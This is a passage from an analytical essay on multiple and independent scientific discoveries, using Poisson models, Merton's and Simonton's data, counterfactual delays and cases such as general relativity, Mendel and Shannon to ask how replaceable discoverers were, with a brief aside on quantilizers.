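This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare and independent events, such as accidents at a road junction.

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, applied the Poisson distribution to multiples in the 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching into a tree of 1,000 apples and grabbing one at random, so the mean number of hands per apple, *m*, is 1. About 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three, and 19 get four or more. So 42% of the apples that anybody picks are multiples, even though more than a third of the crop stays on the tree.

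### How many discoveries nobody made

Someone who sees only the picked apples can run the calculation backwards. Among the discoveries that at least one person makes,

share that are multiples = 1 − *m*/(eᵐ − 1).

Each share of multiples therefore implies a value of the mean, *m*, and e⁻ᵐ then gives the share of possible discoveries that nobody made. In Potter's narrower count of historic inventions, 38% were multiples, which implies a mean of about 0.89. Out of 1,000 inventions within reach in the period, 365 would have one inventor, 224 would have two or more, and 411 would have none. The 2.9% that Clancy reports for protein structures implies a mean of only 0.06, with 94% missed.

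"Missed" here means that nobody made the discovery while a second one would still have counted as independent, though somebody may well make it later. The protein figure also depends heavily on the assumption that researchers choose proteins without knowing what others are working on. Structural biologists check for rivals before they start, which spreads them more evenly over the available proteins than chance would, so the true share missed could be well below 94%.

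### Simonton's case against genius and inevitability

Kroeber and Merton took multiples as a sign that discoveries were bound to happen. Simonton used the Poisson model to argue nearly the opposite. In 1978 he reported that the model could predict almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. Its mean was low enough to imply a large proportion of total failures, in which no one makes the discovery. He later called these failures "nulltons" and put their probability at over one third, which would make a good deal of scientific progress indeterminate.

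For a discovery to be 99% certain, the mean number of discoverers, *m*, has to be about 4.6. At that mean, 95% of all discoveries made would be multiples, but even Potter's broad count of famous inventions reaches only 55%. Merton's defence is that many singletons would have become multiples if publication hadn't led other researchers to stop. The simple model makes no allowance for this, because it assumes that one person's discovery doesn't affect whether others make it too.

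Simonton also concluded that, because luck matters so much, the "great genius" theory is no more tenable than the idea that discoveries are inevitable. In 1979 he tested explanations based on genius, chance and the spirit of the times against data on 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance fit the data best, followed by the spirit of the times.

The shape of the distribution cannot show whether a few geniuses make most discoveries, because a sum of many small chances is roughly Poisson even when the chances are very unequal. Suppose a field has 500 people, of whom ten each have an 8% chance of making a given discovery and the other 490 each have a chance of 1 in 5,000. On average, about 0.9 people make each discovery, and the field misses 39% of such discoveries. If all 500 people had the same chance and the average were unchanged, the field would miss 41%. In the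 unequal field, the top ten are each 400 times as likely to succeed as anyone else and make nearly 90% of the discoveries, yet the two fields would produce similar lists of multiples. The Poisson fit does, however, count against the existence of a genius who almost never fails.

### Merton's list against the model

Merton's 264 multiples consist of 179 doublets (two discoverers), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets, 6 quintuplets and 11 with six or more discoverers. By coincidence, Price's tree also yields 264 multiples, so the two sets of counts are easy to compare.

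| Discoverers | Merton's list | Price's apples (mean 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The apple model seemed to fit because it accounts for about 99% of the variation between the rows. That figure is so high because doublets and triplets are so numerous. But the model predicts fewer than one multiple with six or more discoverers, and Merton had 11. Raising the mean to 1.4 increases the prediction only to two, and it gives too few doublets (156) and far too many triplets (73).

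A sharper test uses the ratios between rows. In a Poisson distribution, the number of cases with *k* + 1 discoverers is *m*/(*k* + 1) times the number with *k*, so each pair of neighbouring rows gives an estimate of *m*, and these estimates should agree. Merton's doublets and triplets give 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. The triplets and quadruplets give 4 × 17/51, or 1.33, and the quadruplets and quintuplets give 5 × 6/17, or 1.76. The last estimate rests on very few cases, but the estimates rise steadily, and there are also more very large multiples than a Poisson distribution with a single *m* predicts.

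Gaps in the list are unlikely to explain the rise. Doublets are the easiest multiples to overlook, so a complete list would contain more of them. That would lower the first estimate and make the rise steeper. Loose definitions might explain part of the rise, because they add discoverers.

The most likely explanation is that problems differ in difficulty and in how many people work on them, so each has its own mean. The statistician Herbert Robbins showed in 1956 that in this situation the ratios give the average mean among the cases with *k* events. On that reading, the average mean was 0.85 for problems that two people solved and 1.76 for problems that four people solved.

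Unequal means can greatly raise the estimate of what people missed. Suppose there are 100 popular problems with a mean of 3 and 1,400 neglected ones with a mean of 0.1. About 38% of the discoveries made will be multiples, the same share as in Potter's data, but people will miss 85% of the discoveries within reach, compared with 41% in the simple model. If searchers work independently, 41% is the lowest figure compatible with that share of multiples, and any spread in the means raises it.

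In this example researchers solve 95 of the 100 popular problems but only about 133 of the 1,400 neglected ones, so "inevitable" fairly describes only the popular ones. The overall figure of 85% unsolved means little by itself, because it depends on how many neglected problems one counts as within reach. Simonton met the same difficulty in 1986 with six computer simulations, which successively allowed for such things as communication between researchers and differences in the chance of success. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of nulltons. The counts alone therefore can't show how many possible discoveries nobody made, and that number was the main ground for denying inevitability.

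### News that stops the search

Augustine Brannigan, the sociologist who questioned the rediscovery of Mendel, proposed a different model with Richard Wanner in 1983. Simonton describes it as a Poisson distribution with negative contagion. Each discovery lowers the chance that someone else will make the same one, because the news spreads and other people stop looking. Brannigan and Wanner offered the model in support of the older view that discoveries come when the time is ripe, with communication determining how many people make a discovery before hearing that someone else has.

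Negative contagion should make large multiples rarer than in a simple Poisson distribution, but Merton's list has too many of them to fit. Simonton made a version of this point in 1986, when he estimated the contagion in three lists, including his own, and found it small and positive. This counts against the model as Brannigan and Wanner stated it. News may still have an effect, because differences in popularity push the number of large multiples up while communication pushes it down, and a list records only the net result.

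If researchers do stop searching once they hear of a discovery, multiple discoveries should be rarer in fields where news travels quickly. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) adapted the method that Kim and colleagues had used in physics to papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. It searched for pairs of papers from the same year, with no author in common, that later researchers used in nearly the same way. Filtering reduced 483,809 pairs to 162 candidates. In only four of these were both papers on the same topic, and one pair passed the final check. The study concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. It suggests that preprints, which researchers post online before formal publication, turn parallel discoveries into a sequence in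 which each paper cites the last.

That explanation is plausible, but the final check counted a pair only if neither paper cited the other. Teams that learn of each other in time usually cite each other. The J/ψ teams did so in 1974, and in one of the physics papers that Kim and colleagues examined, Hirokazu Miyake and others wrote in 2013 that they had recently become aware of similar work by a rival group. Excluding such pairs will leave few simultaneous discoveries in any field with good communication, even if people are making many. And if preprints do stop rivals from finishing their work, we could infer very little from a low rate of multiples in AI about how many people could have made each discovery.

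### Chances that change over time

In Price's model, the pickers all reach at once, but researchers may work on a problem for decades. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (Lipton, 2011) presents a model by the computer scientist Ken Regan that includes time. In Regan's model, once somebody states a conjecture, a proof is equally likely to arrive in any year. A second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before news of the first gets around.

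With a period of a year and an average wait of *T* years, the chance of shared credit is 1 − e^(−1/*T*), or roughly 1/*T*. Lipton estimated *T* from five theorems that each had two independent provers. One was the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin both proved it in 1896, some 37 years after Bernhard Riemann's paper made it prominent. The other four took 53, 22, 20 and about 6 years. Lipton rounded the average to 25, which implies that about 4% of prominent theorems should have a second independent prover. He remained puzzled because second provers seemed more common in the fields he knew best.

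Several readers replied that the mistake was assuming a constant chance. The mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that a problem often goes from hopeless to reasonable because other results supply new tools. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, which became much easier after Richard Hamilton's work. Only one person then proved it, but Gowers argued that Hamilton's work had still made an independent second proof much more likely.

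Another reader described how, within a few days in the autumn of 1984, a journal received four announcements of the same new polynomial for telling knots apart. The editors judged that the four groups had worked independently, and published a single paper with six authors. All four groups had been inspired by a knot polynomial that Vaughan Jones had recently found by an unexpected route, through a branch of mathematics called operator algebras. If the chance of the discovery had instead been constant, with an average wait of twenty years, the odds against three more groups finding it within a week of the first would have been billions to one.

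A rising chance fits the second step of the argument, that a discovery comes within reach of several people once the necessary earlier work exists. It also limits what a multiple can show. The four announcements are good evidence that experts who had seen Jones's polynomial could take the next step, but they don't show how hard the polynomial itself was to find. If multiples tend to follow soon after a new tool appears, a history written from multiples will include many easy steps and omit the harder work that made them easy.

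### Long tails and the claim of inevitability

The recent study *Is Science Inevitable?*, by Linzhuo Li, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu, rejects the Poisson model using four datasets: Merton's 264 multiples, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from the Protein Data Bank and 624 from the study's own search of journal articles. In all four, very large multiples are much more common than the model predicts, and a power law fits better. In a power law, the number of cases falls by a constant factor each time the number of discoverers doubles, so the distribution has a long tail.

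The study's own multiples depend on the disruption index, *D*. To calculate it for a given paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (*Nᵢ*), those that cite both (*Nⱼ*), and those that cite only the references (*Nₖ*). Then

*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*).

If the three counts are 250, 50 and 500, *D* is 200/800, or 0.25, which would put the paper in roughly the top 2%. Li and colleagues show that a paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40% of the citations to all its references. A high *D* therefore mostly means that the paper has drawn attention away from that reference, as Watson and Crick's double helix did from Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix. The study took 12,564 papers with a *D* above 0.2 and at least 100 citations, and treated papers as siblings if they had displaced the same reference.

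If two papers displace the same reference, that is weak evidence that they report the same discovery. One of the study's leading examples is simulated annealing, a 1983 method for finding good solutions to problems with very many possible answers, which displaced a 1953 algorithm for simulating liquids. Suppose a statistician had adapted the same algorithm to estimate probabilities, and statisticians had then cited the new version instead of the old one. The two papers would be siblings, even though neither could replace the other. The index also doesn't test whether the later paper's author had read the earlier paper.

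Li and colleagues check whether disruptive papers stay on the topic of the work they displace. In 62% of cases the paper and its top reference share at least one field label, compared with 1.5% for labels picked at random. But there are only 292 labels, some as broad as "molecular biology", and almost all papers would share a field with their top reference more often than chance predicts. The check also compares each paper with its reference, but the relevant question is whether the siblings resemble one another.

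The index can miss a multiple discovery when one rival paper cites another, as happened with the J/ψ. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, explained how particles could have mass, and Higgs cited the other paper. According to Kim and colleagues, this one citation lowers the score of Higgs's paper from 0.28 to −0.27. Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15, so both papers in one of the best-known multiples in modern physics would fall below the threshold of 0.2.

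The long tails don't depend on the index, since they also appear in the three other datasets, and they agree with the rising ratios in Merton's list. Li and colleagues' further claim, that breakthroughs are inevitable because they arise from their historical context and not from isolated genius, is much harder to defend. We would expect a long tail if a few problems attract many researchers and most attract hardly any, and in that case many discoveries within reach will go unmade. All four datasets leave out the problems that nobody solved, so they can't measure how often this happens. The study's numbers also fit poorly with its subtitle, which describes breakthroughs as "Multiple, Not Singular", because the 624 multiples would need to average about ten papers each for even half of the 12,564 papers to belong to one.

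### From the number of discoverers to the rarity of the feat

In every version of the model, the counts depend on *N* and *p* only through their product. This limitation matters more to the argument about ordinary steps than the shape of the tail does. Potter's 38% fits 89 people with a 1 in 100 chance each (under 7 bits) as well as it fits 890,000 people with a one in a million chance each (about 20 bits). Merton noted this problem in 1963, writing that nobody knew how many scientists, and "of what degrees of competence", it takes to make a solution likely.

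The following figures are a rough calculation, not a published estimate. If two people in a field of 500 make the same discovery, the best estimate of *p* is 2/500, or 1 in 250, which is about 8 bits. To be 95% sure of getting that discovery, a funder would need to support about 750 such people, and on average three of them would make it.

Two successes make a very small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which allows 6 to 11 bits. Historians also pick such cases because they had two discoverers, which biases the estimate of bits downwards. If each specialist's chance were 1 in 5,000, which is over 12 bits, about one problem in 200 would still have two or more discoverers, and those are the problems that would get onto the lists.

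The 8 bits may represent luck or talent. If all 500 specialists had the same chance, the two discoverers were lucky, and luck accounts for all 8 bits. If only five of the 500 could have done it, and each of the five had a 40% chance, then being one of the five accounts for 6.6 bits and luck for the other 1.3. Choosing the right problem can also account for some of the bits. If only 20 of the 500 were working on it, each had a 1 in 10 chance of solving it, and being among the 20 accounts for more than half of the 8 bits. We can't tell from the counts whether the discoverers were among the 20 through insight or by an accident of who supervised whom.

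The 500 specialists are also unusual. If the field contains one person in every 100,000, membership adds about 17 bits, and the discoverers become one in 25 million of the general population, or nearly 25 bits. As with Newton and Leibniz, the same feat looks ordinary or extreme depending on the reference class. This choice is open to abuse, because a narrow enough class will make any discoverer look ordinary. Lavoisier, for example, may not stand out among the few chemists who distrusted phlogiston, owned a good balance and had met Priestley. A fair reference class has to be defined by things that were visible before anyone succeeded, such as training and access to the problem.

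A quantilizer samples from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, and its designer chooses the reference class. If the base distribution is work by the 500 specialists, a *q* of 1 in 250 would find the discovery nearly every time, provided the proxy ranked it above everything else. With that *q*, no harmful action could become more than 250 times as likely as it is among those specialists. If the base distribution is drawn from the whole population, *q* would have to be about 1 in 25 million to do as well, and the limit on harmful actions would be 100,000 times weaker.

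## Discoveries that came late or from one source only

Most discoveries have only one known discoverer, so lists of multiples leave them out. To judge how replaceable these discoverers were, we need to estimate the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the discovery would have come without its discoverer. A delay of a year or two would mean somebody else was close behind, while a delay of fifty years would mean nobody was, perhaps because the problem was hard or because it interested no one.

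### Results that went missing

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, treated singletons, discoveries made only once, as multiples that publication had cut short. This is hard to test when a discovery is published, because others may hear of it before they can make it themselves. But some discoverers didn't publish, and their private papers show how long others took to reach the same result independently.

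According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton's own example was the English physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that others later rediscovered. By 1773 Cavendish had shown that electrical force weakens with the square of the distance, and Coulomb published the same law 12 years later. In 1781 Cavendish, who judged currents by the strength of the shocks they gave, found that current is proportional to what we now call voltage. Georg Ohm published that law 46 years later, in 1827.

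Some delays were much longer. In about 1805 the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a fast way to break periodic data into simple waves. Editors printed it in 1866, after his death, and hardly anyone noticed. Other people found partial versions, but the general method, now called the fast Fourier transform, became widely known only when James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965. By then computers had made it extremely useful.

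These examples favour Merton because of how historians find them. We recognize Ohm's law in Cavendish's notes because Ohm made it famous. A better test would be a lost result that turned up before anyone had repeated it. In 1976 George Andrews found a manuscript in a Cambridge library that Srinivasa Ramanujan had written in the last year of his life, 1919–20. It contained more than 600 formulas. Mathematicians had found some of them in the meantime, but many were new, and proving them all took decades. Merton could reply that few people worked in that area and that somebody would have got there eventually. That may be true, but if the claim allows unlimited time, we can't use it to judge how long the discoveries would have been delayed.

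A change in patent rules tests more systematically whether publication stops rivals. From 2000, the United States patent office disclosed most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues, whose study Clancy reviews, found that earlier disclosure reduced the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones by 5 to 15%. So news of others' work prevents some duplication, as Merton thought. The effect is modest, but the new rule only made disclosure earlier, and many inventors don't search the patent record at all.

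### A calculation of the delay

Clancy has tried to convert rates of multiple discovery into delays. The better studies of scientific papers suggest a 2 to 3% chance that a rival will publish first. Suppose that a project takes one year, that the researcher abandons it, and that somebody else still has the same chance of completing it in each later year. If that yearly chance is *h*, then

chance that nobody has made the discovery after *t* years = (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

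If *h* is between 2 and 3%, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years is 54 to 67%. If the 2 to 3% instead covers a whole two-year project, that chance rises to 74 to 82%. The same formula gives the median wait, the time by which the discovery has a 50% chance of having been made.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
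| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

Clancy points out two weaknesses in the calculation. It assumes a constant yearly chance of rediscovery, although the chance might rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other topics. It also treats all ideas alike. Suppose that a tenth of ideas are popular and have a 21% yearly chance of rediscovery, while the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%, but after 20 years people will have missed fewer than 1% of the popular ideas and 74% of ideas overall, compared with 54% if every idea had a 3% chance.

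The starting figure may also be too low. Researchers avoid problems they know a rival is working on, as structural biologists do, and some would presumably take up a problem if the rival left it. The chance of being beaten to a result may therefore understate the chance that someone else would have reached it in the rival's absence.

Clancy thinks that 10% a year may be closer to the truth for ideas that look important in advance, because they attract many more people. On that view, the central parts of scientific knowledge are fairly secure, but the minor ones are not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before another tries. This seems right, and it limits the second step of the argument, that a discovery comes within reach of several people once the earlier work exists.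 Hundreds of people can be in a position to find an idea for decades without any of them trying.

### Scientific communities cut off from each other

If other scientists could be relied on to make a discovery when its original discoverer did not, two scientific communities that lost contact should go on making much the same discoveries. The First World War nearly created this situation by dividing the Allied countries from Germany and its partners (the Central camp), and Allied scientists then boycotted Central scientists until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how this division affected science.

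The separation was substantial but incomplete. Iaria and colleagues used Harvard librarians' date stamps to find that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The share of citations that went to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were more likely unaware of the new work than unwilling to cite the enemy.

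Iaria and colleagues then measured the similarity of paper titles, using a program that groups words by topic. After 1914, titles from opposing camps became less similar by half a standard deviation, relative to titles from the same country. Clancy notes that the gap widened each year of the war and stopped widening once journals began to circulate again.

The split also reduced scientists' output. American biochemists had relied on leading work from the Central countries, while American biologists had relied more on work from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work produced less research of the kind that earned Nobel nominations. The decline was largest among the more productive scientists. If each camp could quickly have made the other's discoveries, losing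 a few journals should have mattered less. But time spent rediscovering German results would also have reduced American output, so the decline doesn't prove that the Americans couldn't rediscover those results.

Soviet mathematics provides a much longer separation. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, mainly studied how Soviet emigrants affected American mathematicians' careers after 1992, but also documented how far the two communities had diverged. Soviet mathematicians began publishing almost entirely in Russian after 1936, when the authorities attacked Nikolai Luzin for sending his best results abroad. The state opened foreign letters and required permission to publish outside the country.

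By the late 1980s, American mathematicians were publishing about three times as many papers as Soviet mathematicians. If both had worked on the same mix of problems, the ratio of Soviet to American papers would have been about 0.33 in every field. It was 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had built a school in Moscow around subjects that Americans somewhat neglected. John Milnor and Raoul Bott built a similar school in the United States around parts of topology, and Borjas and Doran say nobody in the Soviet Union ever replicated that body of work.

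When contact resumed, American mathematicians learned of results they had not worked out themselves. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, came from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to pre-1990 Soviet papers rose to 40% above its earlier trend. American mathematicians would have had less use for these old papers if they had already duplicated the results.

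But the two sides did duplicate some important work. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, showed that a fast way to solve any one of a large class of hard computing problems would give a fast way to solve them all, and Leonid Levin published essentially the same theory in Moscow in 1973. Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it again in the United States in 1947. Borjas and Doran describe a case from space science. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the earth. Soviet rockets had detected it in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had been available since 1960.

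The divergence between Soviet and Western mathematics shows that a discovery made on one side might not be made on the other, even after decades. It doesn't show that the other side would have failed if it had tried. Soviet mathematicians avoided statistics at least partly because handling sensitive data was politically dangerous, and lagged in computing partly because they lacked equipment. Both gaps reflect Soviet government more than the difficulty of the mathematics. The influx of Soviet mathematicians after 1992 did not greatly increase the total output of American mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already reached the West, or that both sides may have found them independently. He proposes checking how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart, which would be a much better test than a collection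 of anecdotes.

### How long inventions waited

Another approach is to ask how long an invention took to appear once it became possible. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has a list of inventions that seem surprisingly late, such as the wheel and the bicycle. Potter, whose survey found multiple efforts behind 55% of historic inventions, later expanded the list with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Potter systematically examined whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not have, and useful technologies tended to appear quite soon after they became feasible.

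The aeroplane is one example of an invention that came late. It needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, which became available in about 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, roughly 15 years later.

If an invention has the same chance of appearing each year after it becomes possible, losing the inventor restarts the wait, and the average delay is about as long as the average wait. Short waits therefore imply short delays on average. Without the Wrights, the aeroplane would probably have been delayed by less than 15 years, because the number of people trying to build one had grown. Samuel Langley's machine crashed nine days before the Wrights flew, and Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906.

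Deciding when an invention became possible is difficult. The Wrights also needed a way to control an aircraft in three directions and reliable data on wings, which they got by building their own wind tunnel in 1901. If these count as preconditions, the aeroplane was invented almost as soon as it became possible, but if they count as part of the invention, it came 15 years after it became possible. Marginal Revolution observes that some apparently late ideas turn out to have needed a precursor that nobody had considered. Anyone who knows how an invention came about, whether a historian or an AI model, can easily mistake the steps that happened to precede it for steps it required, which would make delays look shorter than they were. The method also leaves out anything that has been possible for a century but still doesn't exist.

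An invention may come late for reasons other than difficulty. Karl von Drais built a steerable two-wheeler in 1817, but riders pushed it along with their feet, and bicycles with pedals became common only in the 1860s. Poor roads and expensive metalwork may explain part of that gap, and perhaps very few people thought a better two-wheeler was worth the effort.

### Three candidates

Averages may hide a few discoveries that depended on one person. The most commonly proposed examples include general relativity, Mendel's laws and Shannon's information theory.

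**General relativity.** Einstein took eight years to develop his theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. He started in 1907, when he realized that a person in free fall feels no weight, and presented the final equations on 25 November 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert had presented a closely related theory five days earlier, and historians still argue about how near it was to Einstein's final theory. If Einstein had died that October, somebody else would probably have completed the theory within months.

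But Hilbert had taken up the problem after hearing Einstein lecture on it that summer, and without Einstein's work since 1907 he would have had much less to start from. The delay would therefore be far longer if we imagine the discoverer disappearing early rather than late. The main rival in 1913 was a simpler theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which was consistent with special relativity but got the orbit of Mercury wrong and predicted that gravity would not bend starlight.

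Einstein's collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled suggesting to him that others would soon have found special relativity, the 1905 theory of space and time without gravity. Einstein agreed, but doubted that anyone would yet have found the general theory. Physicists later found another route to it. Starting in the 1930s, they studied how a force would behave if a massless particle of a certain kind carried it, and between the 1950s and 1970 several of them showed that this leads to Einstein's equations. They already knew those equations, which must have helped. If Einstein had never worked on gravity, the general theory might plausibly have come 20 to 50 years later, but nobody can narrow the range much.

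**Mendel's laws.** This case comes close to testing whether others would make a discovery without its first discoverer. Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants that differed in a single trait, such as round and wrinkled seeds. The first generation all had round seeds. In the next, Mendel counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, nearly three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two hereditary factors and passes one on at random. His paper came out in 1866 and had almost no influence until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results.

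The delay after Mendel's paper was about 34 years, if the later work was independent. Correns had read the paper in 1896, and historians disagree about how much de Vries had worked out before seeing it. But in 1901 William Spillman, an American wheat breeder, reported similar patterns, apparently without knowing about Mendel, so the true delay was probably not much longer.

Mendel's experiment needed no new instrument, and a patient gardener could have done it centuries earlier. Darwin came close to finding the same laws. In an 1868 book, he reported crossing two kinds of snapdragon and getting 88 plants of one kind and 37 of the other in the second generation, a ratio of 2.4 to one, but he didn't see what it meant. Mendel's laws are a good example of Clancy's fragile ideas. They came late because hardly anyone thought that counting offspring would explain heredity. By 1900, new knowledge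 of cells and chromosomes had made the subject much more attractive. Although Mendel was far ahead of his time, science would have lost very little without him, because almost nobody used his work before other people repeated it.

**Information theory.** In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a theory of how much information a noisy channel can carry. For a common type of noise, the limit in binary digits per second is

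*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *W* is the range of frequencies available and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 binary digits per second.

Shannon's formula was a multiple discovery. Ralph Hartley, also at Bell Labs, had measured information with logarithms in 1928. In their 2014 historical study, Olivier Rioul and José Carlos Magossi list several other people, including Norbert Wiener, who published similar formulas in or around 1948. Without Shannon, the formula would have appeared a few months later.

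Shannon alone proved that the limit can be approached almost without error. Engineers generally assumed that to make errors rarer they had to send more slowly, for instance by repeating everything. Shannon showed that at any rate below *C*, some code makes errors as rare as anyone likes. His proof shows that codes chosen at random have a low error rate on average, so at least one of them must be good, but it doesn't construct one. No one else seems to have been near this result. Richard Hamming, a colleague at Bell Labs, was already designing practical error-correcting codes, and that work might have led somebody to ask the same question. A reasonable guess is that without Shannon the proof would have come perhaps ten years later.

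Whether general relativity and information theory each came from one source depends on what counts as the discovery. Hilbert came close to the final equations of general relativity, but he had built on Einstein's earlier work. Wiener published a formula similar to Shannon's, but nobody seems to have been near Shannon's proof. Mendel had no close rival for about 34 years, and then several people, including Correns, reported similar results almost at once. Someone could cite Hilbert, Correns and Wiener to argue that these discoveries were inevitable, or the years before 1915, 1900 and 1948 to argue that they required irreplaceable people.

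### Whether it would have been the same discovery

A delay has a definite length only if the later discovery would have been the same one, and philosophers disagree about whether it would. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Ian Hacking described this as a disagreement between inevitability and contingency. Inevitabilists believe that any successful investigation of the same subject would eventually reach equivalent results. Contingentists believe that a different science could have been just as successful without, say, quarks. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argued this about quarks in 1984, and later edited *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), a collection on the dispute, with the philosophers Léna Soler and Emiliano Trizio.

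Critics usually challenge contingentists to produce the alternative science. Contingentists can answer that the world has supported only one physics at a time, so it's no surprise that nobody has built a second. The philosopher James Cushing offered a partial example in 1994. Standard quantum mechanics treats chance as basic, but in 1952 David Bohm published a version in which particles have definite paths. Cushing argued that if physicists had developed that version first, in the 1920s, it might now be the standard one. The two versions make the same predictions for every experiment they both cover, so the example supports contingency about how physicists picture the world more than about what they can predict.

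Hacking took a middle position. He thought that the world largely fixes the answer once people ask a definite question, but that the questions they ask depend on history. This fits the evidence from divided communities quite well. Soviet and American mathematicians proved different theorems because they were asking about different things, but their theorems never contradicted each other.

The historian Peter Bowler applied this kind of reasoning to natural selection in *Darwin Deleted* (2013), which imagines that Darwin drowned during the *Beagle*'s voyage. Bowler thinks biologists would still have accepted evolution in the later nineteenth century, but mostly through other theories, and that natural selection would have become prominent only in the early twentieth. He doubts that Wallace could have taken Darwin's place. Kroeber was certain that someone else would have proposed the theory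 almost at once, even without Wallace. They may disagree less than they seem to, because Kroeber was asking when somebody would have had the idea, and Bowler when it would have changed biology.

The dispute matters here mainly because it shows that an estimate of a discovery's difficulty depends on how the discovery is described. If "the same discovery" means equations that make the same predictions, there were at least two routes to general relativity, and without Einstein someone else needed to find only one of them. If it means the idea that gravity is curved space and time, there may have been only one route, and without Einstein the discovery could have come much later.

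## Whether many small steps amount to weak optimization

The case for ordinary steps must also assume that a long series of small selections is itself a small selection. Breaking a hard search into stages can make it take far less work, but it doesn't make the final result any less rare, and some kinds of harm depend on that rarity.

### How stages save attempts

A lock with ten dials, each with eight positions, has 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. If only one combination opens it, a burglar who tries whole combinations at random will need about that many attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the burglar can solve one dial at a time. Each dial takes about eight attempts, so the whole lock takes about 80.

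The clicks save effort because the burglar can keep each success and move on. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, the burglar is back to a billion attempts. Scientific problems also differ in whether they give feedback on partial progress. The volunteers with the rolling wheel got feedback after every small improvement, while astronomers who compared Copernicus with Ptolemy on accuracy alone got none.

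The stages also need to be about equally hard. Suppose one dial takes 20 of the 30 bits and the other nine share the remaining ten. The nine easy dials take about 20 attempts in total and the hard one takes about a million, so making the easy dials easier would save almost nothing.

This limits what a history of multiple discoveries can show. Suppose 100 researchers in a field each make one attempt a month. At a stage where one attempt in eight succeeds, about a dozen of them would succeed in the first month. At the 20-bit stage, the field would wait nearly 900 years on average for one success. A historian could list dozens of multiples from the easy stages and still know nothing about the stage that accounted for most of the time the discovery took.

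Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a wrong position clicks one time in 20. Then about 74% of the positions that click will be right, and the chance that all ten are right is only 5%. The burglar can start again whenever the lock fails to open, which brings the total to about 1,200 attempts, still far below a billion. But somebody with only one chance to open the lock would fail about 95% of the time.

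### The largest step that nobody can split

For the argument about breakthroughs, the number of steps matters much less than the size of the largest step that nobody can split into smaller ones. The development of calculus produced many finished results along the way that other mathematicians could check and use, such as the proofs by Gregory and Barrow. Shannon's proof that a noisy channel can carry messages almost without error seems to have had no intermediate result of that kind.

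Whether people can split a large step into small ones depends partly on how much time and experimental work they are willing to put in. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagines an alternate Earth where nobody makes Einstein's leap to general relativity. Physicists there patch Newton's theory to fit the orbit of Mercury. Decades later they find that atomic clocks on aeroplanes run slightly fast, and add another patch. Eventually somebody notices that all the patches follow from one simple set of equations. The real Einstein used almost no data about gravity and worked from the general character of the other laws of physics. The physicists on the alternate Earth take many small steps instead of his large one, but they need decades and more experiments to do it.

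The last of those small steps might still be hard, as it was for the astronomers who kept adjusting Ptolemy's circles.

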